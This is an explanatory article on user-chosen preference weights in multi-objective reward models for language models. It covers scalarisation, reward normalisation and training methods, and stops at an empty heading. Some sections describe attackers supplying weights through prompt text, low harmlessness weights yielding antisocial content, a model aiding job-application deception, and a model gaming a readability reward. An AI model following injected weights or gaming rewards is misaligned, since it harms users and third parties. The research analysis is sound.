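# User-chosen preference weights in multi-objective reward models, and how they hold up under adversarial prompting

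## What are preference weights, and why let users choose them?

Preference weights are non-negative numbers, summing to 1, that set how much each of several qualities counts in judging an answer. For language models, these qualities, or objectives, include helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity. A developer can fix the weights during training. Some models instead accept them along with the question, so one person can ask for 80% helpfulness and 20% brevity and the next person for the reverse. The idea is much older than language models and comes from multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), the branch of operations research that studies choices in which criteria conflict, such as price, comfort and safety when buying a car.

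Language models learn what people like largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a basic three-step recipe. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements, typically choices between two answers to the same prompt, and use them to train a reward model, which scores the quality of answers. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Today's models also go through other training stages, but developers still mainly use RLHF to shape style and match tastes that are hard to specify.

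To get from choices to scores, developers borrow a formula from the study of human decisions, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When the scores are equal, the formula predicts that people will choose A half the time, and when A leads by 2 points, about 88% of the time. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. The formula treats disagreement between people only as random noise around a single shared score.

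### Why one score is not enough

That assumption looks wrong. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes behind two datasets of human comparisons. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures exclude pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one.

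In samples the researchers labelled by hand, length was the most common cause of disagreement, contributing to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Standard reward models gave contested pairs about as wide a margin as pairs the annotators agreed on, even when trained on every annotator's vote, not just the majority's. A language model trained on such scores learns to write for one side of the disagreement. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, describe the result as a model for the "average user", which gives long answers to a minority who want short ones.

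In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, and acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that, with 500 million people using the product each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

User-chosen weights would fix only some of this disagreement. About a fifth of the disagreements in each dataset involved prompts that people could reasonably read in two ways, and others came from factual errors that some annotators missed or forgave. A brevity setting would not resolve either kind. In MultiPref, 16% of the disagreements involved refusals on safety grounds, such as one to a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. Those are also real differences of opinion, but it is much less obvious that each user should get their own setting for them.

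### From a list of scores to one number

A multi-objective reward model gives each answer a reward vector: a list of scores, one per objective. Wang and colleagues train theirs to predict human ratings, partly from a dataset in which annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. To rank answers, one still has to turn the list into a single number. The usual way is a weighted sum, also called linear scalarisation, which multiplies each reward by its weight and adds up the results:

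R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Suppose a user asks what inflation is, and there are three possible answers, each scored out of 10. The last three columns give each answer's weighted sum for different weights on helpfulness and brevity, in that order.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Brevity | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a full page | 9 | 2 | **7.6** | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| B: a paragraph | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | **6.5** | 6.2 |
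| C: one line | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 6.0 | **7.8** |

The full page wins when helpfulness has a weight above 2/3, the single line wins when it has a weight below 3/7, and the paragraph wins in between. (This assumes that a point of brevity and a point of helpfulness are comparable, which may not be true, as the next section discusses.) All three answers lie on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where no objective can improve without another getting worse. A rambling answer that scores 6 for helpfulness and 2 for brevity would not be on the front, because the full page is just as brief and more helpful, so nobody who cares about these two objectives has a reason to pick it.

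The possible lists of weights form a simplex, which is a line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) for two objectives and a triangle for three. Wang and colleagues instead represent a preference as a direction, an arrow of length 1 in reward space. The squares of its entries sum to 1, and the entries may be negative. All such arrows make up the unit sphere. Their first objective is helpfulness and their second is verbosity, so the direction (0.8, −0.6) rewards helpfulness and penalizes verbosity.

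The two representations often rank answers the same way. If verbosity in the example is 10 minus brevity, the three answers have verbosity scores of 8, 4 and 1. The direction (0.8, −0.6) then gives totals of 2.4, 3.2 and 1.8, so the paragraph scores highest, as it does with weights of about 0.57 on helpfulness and 0.43 on brevity. But the sphere also allows negative entries, which the simplex rules out. These are useful for attributes like verbosity, but a negative entry for harmlessness would reward harm.

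So far the example has treated the model as picking from a list, and a language model does not do that. It assigns a probability to every answer it could write, and training shifts those probabilities. If training chases reward alone, the model can drift into text that scores well and reads terribly. Lambert mentions repeated text, sudden switches of language and tidy-looking mathematics with badly wrong answers. Developers therefore keep the model from which training starts as a reference model, and charge the new model for moving away from it. Training then maximises

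(average R) − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over answers the new model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and large when the new model often gives answers that the reference model would almost never give. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use this KL penalty.

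The number β sets how heavy the penalty is. Zeng and colleagues give a formula for the ideal result, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(R/β). Suppose the reference model writes the three answers about inflation equally often, and the user picks equal weights. With β at 1, the new model writes the paragraph about half the time, the single line 31% of the time and the full page 19%. With β at 0.1, it writes the paragraph more than 99% of the time. The same weights can therefore produce quite different behaviour, depending on a penalty and a starting model that the user never sees.

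### How the method reached language models

Decision analysts have used weighted sums since the 1950s. In the textbook version, an analyst lists the options, scores each one on every criterion, asks the decision-maker for weights and recommends the option with the highest total. This works for a choice among five cars, but it is harder when the options are ways of acting over time, because there are far too many to list. Multi-objective reinforcement learning addresses this problem.

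*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a public transport system that has to trade off travel time against pollution. The price of pollution credits changes daily, and working out a new plan every day may be infeasible. So the planners compute a set of plans in advance that includes the best one for every possible price, then pick from it once they know the price. The survey calls this the "unknown weights" scenario. Developers of a language model with user-chosen weights are in much the same position, because they have to train it before they know which weights users will choose.

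Lee, Cho and Park (2026) describe the remaining steps in *Which Preferences to Train On?*. Researchers first replaced the single reward in RLHF with the weighted sum, using a separate training run for each choice of weights. This takes far too much compute if users can choose weights freely. Later methods either blend a handful of specialised models or train one preference-conditioned model, which takes the weights as part of its input and adapts its answers to them.

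Roijers and colleagues point out that decision analysts normally show people the alternatives before asking what they prefer, because weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing among real options. A user who enters weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has to weigh a hypothetical trade-off. But a chatbot user can try different weights in a few seconds, while someone planning a railway line can't easily try again.

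### Who sets the weights

The developer usually chooses the weights, without input from the user. In its explanation of the flattering update, OpenAI wrote that the set of reward signals and "their relative weighting" shape the behaviour that training produces. The developer can also let the training algorithm set the weights, again without input from the user. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to adjust them automatically during training.

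*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) objects to leaving the choice of trade-off to engineers. An engineer who writes down a single reward has to guess both what the real decision-makers want (a government, in the paper's example of a water reservoir) and what changing the weights will do. People also change their minds, and a system with one built-in trade-off then needs retraining or updating.

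An operator, meaning a company that builds a product on someone else's model, could also set the weights in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Wang and colleagues' model takes its weights from there. Users could set the weights themselves, or a separate network could choose suitable weights for each prompt, as in the "prompt-aware" method of *Preference Orchestrator* (2025). The system could also estimate a user's weights from a handful of past choices, as in the personalisation methods described in the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026).

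Consumer products offer cruder controls. Since December 2025, ChatGPT users have been able to adjust traits such as warmth and emoji use, as Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. The options for warmth are More, Default and Less, and the help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says only that the model "will try to follow that style". This resembles choosing weights, but users don't set numerical weights that sum to 1.

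The argument from Hayes and colleagues is persuasive for brevity, where the person who picks the setting lives with the result, but weaker for harmlessness, where other people may be harmed. *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (2024) tested Llama-2-7b, a small open model, with different weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. At 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, the answers became much more informative and detailed, but they also included antisocial content that criminals could exploit. The control was working as designed, and no one had to trick the model to get this content.

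An attacker could also choose the weights, even if the developer didn't intend it. Adversarial prompting means writing input to make a model behave in ways its developer meant to prevent. Lee and colleagues put the weights at the start of the prompt in ordinary English, as a percentage for each objective. This is easy to do and requires no change to the model's architecture. But it makes the weights the same kind of text as everything else in the prompt, so the model may have no reliable way to tell who wrote them.

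### Three meanings of "robust"

Researchers use "robust" for at least three properties of reward models with user-chosen weights, and readers can easily mistake evidence of one property for evidence of another.

Lee and colleagues aim for a model that performs well under every choice of weights. Their method keeps shifting training towards the weights the model currently handles worst. Formally, it maximises the minimum expected weighted sum over a family of probability distributions on the simplex. They call the shifting distribution an adversary, but it affects only the weights used in training and involves no hostile prompts.

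"Robust" can also mean that small changes in the weights have small effects. In the inflation example, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.66 to 0.67 changes the top answer from the paragraph to the full page, and the brevity score drops from 6 to 2. A strong KL penalty makes this shift gradual. With β at 1, the same change in weight barely affects the odds between the two answers, because the model was already writing both about equally often.

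In security, the word refers to whether hostile text can defeat the control by overriding the user's weights, supplying different ones, or getting a harmful answer while the weights still favour safety. Good results on the other two properties are little evidence of this, because a model that smoothly and accurately follows any weights it receives will also follow an attacker's.

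## What does a weight mean, and when does it mislead?

In the inflation example, the paragraph won with equal weights on helpfulness and brevity. Suppose the developer now scores brevity out of 100 instead of 10, so that the full page gets 20, the paragraph 60 and the single line 90. The answers and the user's preferences haven't changed, but at equal weights the totals become 14.5, 33.5 and 46.5, and the single line wins. To restore the old ranking, the user would have to put about 0.91 on helpfulness and 0.09 on brevity.

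A weight is an exchange rate. Weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on brevity mean that one point of helpfulness is worth four points of brevity, which is uninformative unless a point is defined on each scale. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, compares scores on different criteria to sums of money in pounds, euros and dollars.

### How decision analysts choose weights

The standard method goes back to a 1976 book by Keeney and Raiffa, which the UK government manual *Multi-criteria analysis* describes as the first complete exposition of the subject. Analysts commonly score each option from 0 to 100 on each criterion, with 0 for the worst option being compared and 100 for the best. Only differences between these scores are meaningful, so 80 is not five times as good as 16. A point on one criterion may also be worth more than a point on another, just as a Celsius degree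 is bigger than a Fahrenheit degree.

Asking people how important each criterion is doesn't give the conversion rate. Morton calls such questions meaningless, even though people can answer them. For example, "Which matters more, saving money or saving lives?" has no usable answer. People can work with a more specific question, such as how much to pay for a safety feature that saves a certain number of lives on average.

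Most analysts now use swing weighting, which asks people to compare specific improvements. In Morton's example, a buyer imagines a house with the worst level on the shortlist for every criterion. It costs £220,000, lies far from the centre, has no character and measures 500 square feet. The buyer chooses which criterion to raise first to the best level on the shortlist, then says how much each of the other improvements is worth compared with that one. Cutting the price to £120,000 comes first and gets a weight of 1. Moving to the centre gets 0.85, growing to 700 square feet gets 0.5 and gaining character gets 0.3. Dividing each weight by the total of 2.65 makes them sum to 1 and gives price a weight of 0.38.

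The buyer can check these numbers with a direct trade. They start with a small house at £120,000 and imagine raising its price until it is exactly as attractive as a 700-square-foot house at £220,000. If that price is £180,000, which scores 50 on the buyer's cost scale, then 50 points of cost are worth 100 points of size. Size should therefore get half the weight of cost, which agrees with the first answer.

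Each weight applies to a criterion over a particular range of values. The UK government guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* gives the example of choosing a family car. Most people would call safety highly important, but if every car on the shortlist is about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it hardly helps to choose between them.

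People are rarely sure of their weights, so analysts vary them to see whether the recommendation changes. In a worked example from the same guidance, option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5 with weights of 25%, 50%, 10% and 15% on four criteria. Changing the weights to 20%, 60%, 10% and 10% puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. Results are often less sensitive than this, and Morton advises against pressing people on whether a score is 50 or 51.

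### When scores can be added at all

Even with well-chosen weights, adding scores makes sense only if the criteria are preferentially independent, meaning that one can score an option on each criterion without knowing its scores on the others. *Multi-criteria analysis* gives the example of a trifle, which people enjoy for its proportions of jelly, custard and sponge rather than the amount of each. In Morton's example, a house buyer wants a park or a swimming pool nearby, but cares much less about the pool once there is a park. Merging the two criteria into "places to exercise" solves the problem.

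This condition concerns preferences, so the scores themselves can still be correlated. For example, cars with nicer interiors usually cost more, but most people still want both a nice interior and a low price.

Helpfulness and harmlessness arguably fail the test. More detail improves a recipe but makes instructions for hurting someone more dangerous, so the value of helpfulness depends on what the answer helps with. The simplest remedy in *Multi-criteria analysis* is to first reject every option below some minimum acceptable level, then add up scores only for the rest.

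Adding scores also lets a strength in one quality make up for a weakness in another. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) compares two answers with a reference answer. People prefer the first to the reference 90% of the time on each of two qualities, and the second 99% of the time on one quality but only 45% on the other. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the first answer scores 2.2 + 2.2 and the second 4.6 − 0.2, so they tie at 4.4. The paper's alternative transforms each score before adding them, so that gains beyond a good level count for little. It favours the first, more balanced answer by about 1.8 to 1.

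Overlapping criteria can also lead to double counting. A transport plan that lists both the number of accidents avoided and the money saved by avoiding them may count one benefit twice. *Multi-criteria analysis* suggests a test that compares two drug candidates, identical in cost, financial return and everything else except that one meets a greater medical need. Anyone who prefers that one values medical need for its own sake, and can keep both medical need and financial return as criteria. Double counting can also occur in reward vectors. If annotators mostly call an answer helpful because it is correct, separate rewards for helpfulness and correctness give correctness more weight than the user asked for.

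### Reward scores have no natural unit

Decision analysts build their scales before they ask for weights. Reward models usually come with scales that nobody chose with a trade-off in mind.

The zero point of a reward score is arbitrary. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the predictions, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues point out. The same answer still wins on that prompt, but a harmlessness score of 3 on one prompt and 3 on another need not indicate equally harmless answers.

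The size of a point is also a problem. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) treats it as just as arbitrary as the zero. This goes a little too far for scores fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula, because the data favour one scale. Doubling all the scores would turn a predicted preference of 88% into 98%. But that scale measures how reliably people choose one answer over another, not how much they care. For example, almost everyone can agree on which of two answers is shorter without minding much which one they get. Other rewards use different units. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes combining yes-or-no checks, scored 0 or 1, with the open-ended output of a reward model.

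Karmakar and colleagues derive what happens when a developer simply adds such scores. Take a batch of candidate answers to one prompt. For objective k, let mₖ be the average score in the batch and sₖ the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around that average. Any score can then be written as

rₖ = mₖ + sₖzₖ,

where zₖ says how many standard deviations the answer lies above the average. The weighted sum becomes

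Σ wₖrₖ = Σ (wₖsₖ)zₖ + Σ wₖmₖ.

The last term is the same for every answer in the batch, so it can't affect the ranking. In the other term, all the zₖ have the same spread, so the influence of objective k is proportional to its coefficient wₖsₖ, which is its weight times the standard deviation of its scores. Its effective weight is wₖsₖ divided by the sum of these products over all objectives.

Suppose a helpfulness model gives scores of several points, while an honesty checker gives scores between 0 and 1. The totals below use equal weights.

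| Answer | Helpfulness | Honesty | Raw total | Helpfulness, z | Honesty, z | Total of z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.2 | **3.10** | 0.93 | −1.39 | −0.23 |
| B | 5 | 0.6 | 2.80 | 0.46 | 0.46 | **0.46** |
| C | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 | −1.39 | 0.93 | −0.23 |

The scores have standard deviations of 2.16 for helpfulness and 0.216 for honesty, so equal weights give effective weights of 91% on helpfulness and 9% on honesty. A user who sets the honesty weight to 70% still gets A, the least honest answer, because the effective weight on honesty is only 19%. B wins when the user sets the honesty weight above about 71%, and C wins only above about 98%.

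The same thing happens during training. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) studies Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns to favour those that beat the group's average. The paper proves that, if the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the training signal equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98.

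They then trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability reward dominated training. The model avoided difficult Japanese words until it stopped writing Japanese at all, and "translated" a sentence into simpler English, which scored 0.99 for readability. An AI judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 36% of the time. When the researchers rescaled both rewards to have the same spread, this rose to 69%.

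### Normalising within the batch

*Swiss-Knife* corrects this by using the z-scores directly. For each objective, it subtracts the batch average and divides by the batch standard deviation before applying the weights. Every objective then has a standard deviation of 1, so its effective weight equals its stated weight. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten no longer makes a difference, so a developer can replace one scorer without adjusting all the weights.

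Normalising scores within a batch changes the weights at which each answer wins, but not which answers can win. In the table, all three answers can win with either raw scores or z-scores. With z-scores, A wins when honesty has a weight below 20%, B wins between 20% and 80%, and C wins above 80%. With raw scores, C wins only when honesty has a weight above 98%.

Karmakar and colleagues tested how much this matters by switching normalisation off. Their system steers a model while it writes. A small language model proposes seven next steps, and three scorers rate each step for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The system then picks a step using both the weighted scores and a tournament that compares the candidates in pairs. The test used 60 prompts and 7 weight settings: all the weight on one objective, half on each of two, or a third on each of the three. Another language model graded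 the resulting 420 answers with normalisation and 420 without.

| Objective | Typical spread of raw scores | Implied share at equal weights | Grade with normalisation | Grade without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.0050 | 52.2% | 0.963 | 0.971 |
| Helpfulness | 0.0035 | 39.0% | 0.792 | 0.596 |
| Honesty | 0.0008 | 8.9% | 0.660 | 0.414 |

The spreads were in the ratio 6.4 to 4.5 to 1.0. These rounded figures give shares of about 54%, 38% and 8%, slightly different from the published ones. Removing normalisation cut the balanced score from 0.741 to 0.524. That score is a harmonic mean, so it falls sharply if any of the three grades is low. Honesty, which had the smallest implied share, fell most, while harmlessness, which had the largest, didn't fall.

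This fits the derivation, but it is weaker support than it looks. The underlying model scored 0.975 on harmlessness without steering, so that score had little room to move. A bigger problem is that honesty also fell when it had all the weight, to about 0.40, compared with 0.65 in the main experiment, which used twice as many prompts. Honesty's effective weight in that setting is 100% with or without normalisation, so the spreads of the other two objectives can't explain the drop.

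A likelier cause is a second scale problem that the researchers report. Without normalisation, the tournament result outweighed the scorers by a factor of about 500 in the final choice, so the user's weights had little effect. The researchers acknowledge that their test can't separate the two effects because it removed normalisation everywhere at once. The test shows that mismatched scales can ruin such a system, but not how much of the 0.217 comes from distorted weights between objectives.

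Normalisation also does not fix double counting. If two of three equally weighted rewards are copies of each other, together they get two-thirds of the weight, even when each has a spread of 1. The formula in *MO-GRPO* includes this effect as a covariance term, which grows when rewards rise and fall together, and normalisation does not remove it. *CorrGRPO* (2026) accounts for correlations between rewards when it sets the size of the training signal, but it does not change their relative weights.

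An objective can also dominate simply because it is easier to meet. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). They normalised each reward separately. With the weight on correctness fixed at 1, they lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5. The share of over-long answers on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, changed by only 1.3 and 0.6 percentage points respectively. It clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25.

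Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. Accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, and changes in the weight had a steadier effect. Liu and colleagues present this conditional reward as a fix for unequal difficulty. It also respects preferential independence better than a plain sum does, because a short wrong answer is of little use to anyone.

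### Does the weight still mean the same thing on every prompt?

Normalising per batch makes the exchange rate between rewards depend on which answers are in the batch. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) raises this objection to the method in *GDPO*, noting that dividing each reward by its own spread changes its effective weight in the original units and can alter the ranking.

Suppose there are only two candidates. One scores 6 for helpfulness and 0.90 for honesty, and the other scores 2 and 0.91. Their z-scores on each objective are +1 and −1, however small the gap. With a 60% weight on honesty, the second answer wins, and the user gives up four points of helpfulness for a hundredth of a point of honesty. Now add a third candidate that scores 4 for helpfulness and 0.10 for honesty. It comes last, but it reverses the order of the first two, because it widens the spread of honesty scores so much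 that their honesty z-scores become almost equal.

Decision analysts also rescale to the options at hand, and according to *Multi-criteria analysis*, choosing a local scale or a fixed one should not change the ranking. But they ask for the weights after they know the range. In the car example, the family lowers the weight on safety when the shortlisted cars are equally safe. Batch normalisation instead stretches the tiny differences in safety to full size and leaves the weight unchanged. This amounts to weighting by importance alone, which the UK guidance warns against. Morton makes the more general point that normalisation is an automatic operation and does not represent anyone's preferences.

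The objection also limits the result about reachable trade-offs, which holds only within a single batch. Across many prompts, one set of weights on the z-scores gives a different exchange rate between the raw scores on each prompt, so no single set of weights on the raw scores may select the same answers.

*Qwen-Planner-Agent* softens the problem by adding up the rewards before dividing, which keeps their relative weights. It also sets a minimum on the divisor when the answers differ only in efficiency, so that small differences stay small. This helps only if the original units were sensible.

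*Quark Medical Alignment* instead computes each reward's average and standard deviation once, on a fixed reference set, and uses them throughout training. The paper gives stability as the reason, since batch statistics swing widely while the model is changing quickly. For user-chosen weights, it is more useful that a one-point difference in a normalized score represents the same difference in raw reward on every prompt. If all the candidates are about equally honest, the honesty reward rightly has little effect on which one is chosen.

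A fixed reference set looks like the better choice where users set the weights, provided the developer updates it when the model or the mix of prompts changes a lot. Equal weights would then mean that one standard deviation of honesty, measured across the reference answers, counts as much as one standard deviation of helpfulness. That exchange rate is at least definite, and a developer could illustrate it to users with pairs of answers. It still depends on how much the reference answers happen to vary, whereas in swing weighting it would come from the user's own judgment.

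## How is a language model made to follow the weights a user picks?

A weighted sum of rewards on sensible scales can rank answers under any weights, but developers still need a language model that writes the answers that rank highest. Training takes hours or days, and a user may change the weights at any moment, so most methods do the training in advance and leave only an adjustment that takes little compute for later.

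### One training run per choice of weights

The simplest method, and the first that researchers tried, is to do a separate RLHF run for each choice of weights. This is usually called multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF).

In practice, a developer would train models for a grid of weights and give each user the model whose weights are closest to theirs. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) warn in *Rewarded soups* that a small change in preferences can change the best model a lot, so the grid has to be fine. With steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible choices of weights for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Each choice needs its own stored model and its own reinforcement-learning run, which is expensive and can be unstable.

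MORLHF still serves as the yardstick for the two cheaper families, preference-conditioned models and combinations of specialised ones.

### Directional Preference Alignment

Wang and colleagues represent a user's preference as a vector of length 1, put that vector in the system prompt, and train the model to follow it. They call this method Directional Preference Alignment.

They first built the reward model by giving Mistral-7B, a small open language model, an extra layer that outputs ten scores. Five match the ratings described earlier, from helpfulness to verbosity, which people gave to 37,000 answers in the HelpSteer dataset. The other five match ratings from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated four answers to each of 64,000 prompts on honesty, truthfulness, instruction-following, helpfulness and overall quality. They rescaled all the ratings to 0–100 and trained the model by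 regression, minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings.

The experiments use only two objectives, helpfulness and verbosity. Helpfulness is the average of four UltraFeedback scores, and verbosity is the HelpSteer score. An answer's total is the weighted sum of the two, using the direction's entries as the weights.

Wang and colleagues draw the arrow's angle at random between 0 and −45 degrees during training. At 0 degrees the arrow is (1, 0) and only helpfulness counts. At −45 degrees it is about (0.71, −0.71), so a point of verbosity lowers the score as much as a point of helpfulness raises it. They leave out positive angles because more helpful answers already tend to be longer. They also leave out angles below −45 degrees, so a user who cares more about brevity than helpfulness is choosing weights the model wasn't trained on. The earlier example, (0.8, −0.6),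 is inside the range at about −37 degrees.

Each round of training then goes as follows:

1. Take a prompt and draw five directions.
2. For each direction, put it in the system prompt and have the current model write 16 answers.
3. Score the 16 answers, compute their totals for that direction, keep the best and throw away the other 15.
4. Fine-tune a model on the answers kept, each paired with the direction that selected it.

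Suppose two of the 16 answers score 70 and 65 for helpfulness, and 60 and 45 for verbosity. With weights of (1, 0), the first wins by 70 to 65. With weights of (0.8, −0.6), the second wins by 25 to 20. The fine-tuning data includes the numbers in the system prompt and the answers that follow them, but not the scores.

An ordinary chat model doesn't respond to numbers in its prompt, so for the first round Wang and colleagues trained a temporary model that does, using an older method called SteerLM. This model wrote 80 varied answers to each prompt. They split the prompts into two halves and alternated between them, so that the model writing the answers had not trained on those prompts. Every round restarted from the same initial model, and about 15% of each round's training data was original UltraFeedback answers, to limit forgetting. They ran four rounds, each taking about 60 GPU-hours.

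This procedure has no explicit KL penalty. Presumably the model stays near its starting point because every round restarts there and mostly uses answers that a closely related model generated.

The researchers tested the model on 2,000 new prompts with ten directions and plotted average helpfulness against average verbosity. They compared it with SteerLM and with Zephyr-β, a model trained from the same starting point by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. From the first round on, the new model's front was better than both. For any result from the other two models, some direction gave answers that were, on average, at least as helpful and no more verbose. Each further round improved the front.

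But the scores came from the same reward model that had selected the training answers. They show that the training met its own objective, but they are weaker evidence that people would like the answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts with GPT-4-turbo as the judge, the model beat SteerLM but was only "competitive" with DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4-turbo favor different kinds of answers.

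None of the ten scores measures harmlessness, so these results are about control over style. Wang and colleagues warn that if the reward model fails to recognise harmful content, the language model could produce it.

### Asking for scores instead of stating weights

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also puts numbers in the prompt, but they are the scores the answer should get. Dong, Wang and colleagues first train a model to rate answers from 0 to 9 on seven attributes: quality, helpfulness, humour, creativity, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness. They use it to label a much larger collection of conversations, then train a language model to reproduce each answer given the prompt and the answer's ratings. Bad answers are useful training data too, because the model learns from them what low-rated answers look like.

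In the last step, the language model writes new answers to requests for top quality, and the rating model scores them. The language model then goes through a second round of training on these answers, each labelled with the scores it received. If a request for humour 9 produced an answer rated 4, that answer is labelled 4 for training.

Training the original SteerLM involves no reinforcement learning, but *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that it never explicitly enforces the requested attributes. The paper's own version, SteerLM 2.0, samples several answers to each request and adds a KL term that pulls the model towards those that better reflect the requested values.

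In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) provide a way to turn a user's weights into target scores. They rescale each reward across the whole dataset to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then label every training answer with its rewards to one decimal place. After a first round of training like SteerLM's, they prompt the model for answers with near-maximal scores. They keep the answers that score well on at least one reward and train the model further on those, because the original data contain few answers near the Pareto front. The whole process took about 10% of the GPU time of MORLHF.

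The rule that converts weights to targets in their experiments is simple. With k objectives, any objective with a weight of at least 1/k gets the highest score found in the training data as its target. For a smaller weight w, the target is

lowest score + k × w × (highest score − lowest score).

If the only objectives are helpfulness, weighted 0.8, and brevity, weighted 0.2, the model is asked for maximum helpfulness and for brevity 40% of the way up its range. If the weights are equal, it is asked for the maximum of both, which may be impossible (see the next section).

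Converting weights to target scores changes what a low weight means. In a weighted sum, a weight of 0 on harmlessness makes harmlessness irrelevant, so a safe answer can still be chosen if it is the most helpful one. Under the conversion rule, a weight of 0 sets the target to the lowest harmlessness score in the training data. The model is then told to be as harmful as its worst training examples, even if the user only meant "I don't care about this". A developer who uses target scores for safety should therefore set a fixed harmlessness target and convert only the other weights.

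### Learning from weights written in the prompt

Other methods also put the weights in the prompt, as Directional Preference Alignment does, but replace its "keep the best of 16" step with other training methods. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) add a short instruction before the user's text that names each objective and its weight. At each training step, they draw random weights, have the model write two answers and score both on every objective. The answer with the higher weighted sum of scores becomes the preferred one in a DPO update. They leave the instruction out of the prompt they give the reward models, so the stated weights can't influence the scores.

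The way the random weights were drawn affected the model's behaviour. On a dialogue dataset with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, drawing mostly extreme weights, such as 0.9 and 0.1, produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On a summarisation dataset, drawing mostly balanced weights produced a model that wrote much the same kind of summary whatever weights it was given. The best way to draw the weights had to be found separately for each dataset.

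Even with good settings, methods that use the same weights can behave differently. Gupta and colleagues show how two models answered a user who wanted to use a fake identity to get a job at a bank. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, their model advised against it and listed the risks, while a comparison model trained by reinforcement learning with the same kind of prompt helped with the deception. This is one hand-picked example, but it supports the researchers' conclusion that weights in a prompt "can guide the outcomes but not guarantee them".

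He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, try to make the model match the user's weights more closely. Their method, Multi-Objective Control, also puts the weights before the prompt and trains with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Besides maximizing the weighted sum of rewards, it penalizes the model when its average rewards are too far from the weights. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, training pulls the two average rewards towards 0.7 and 0.3. Each training step balances the weighted sum against the penalty so that the update improves both where possible.

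He and colleagues use a toy task to motivate the penalty, in which a fisherman can catch fish or gather wood. They trained nine separate agents on weighted sums of the two objectives, with the weight on wood running from 0.1 to 0.9. The agents' results did not follow the weights, and one objective dominated. A single agent trained with the penalty followed the weights closely. The method takes about as much compute as ordinary RLHF with one objective, and a 7-billion-parameter model fits on one GPU.

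With the penalty, however, the weights set a level for each reward as well as the exchange rates between rewards. If the second reward is 0.6 and its weight is 0.3, the penalty pushes the reward down, even when this would improve nothing else. The user may want this for humour, but for harmlessness it has the same drawback as a low target score.

### Putting the weights inside the network

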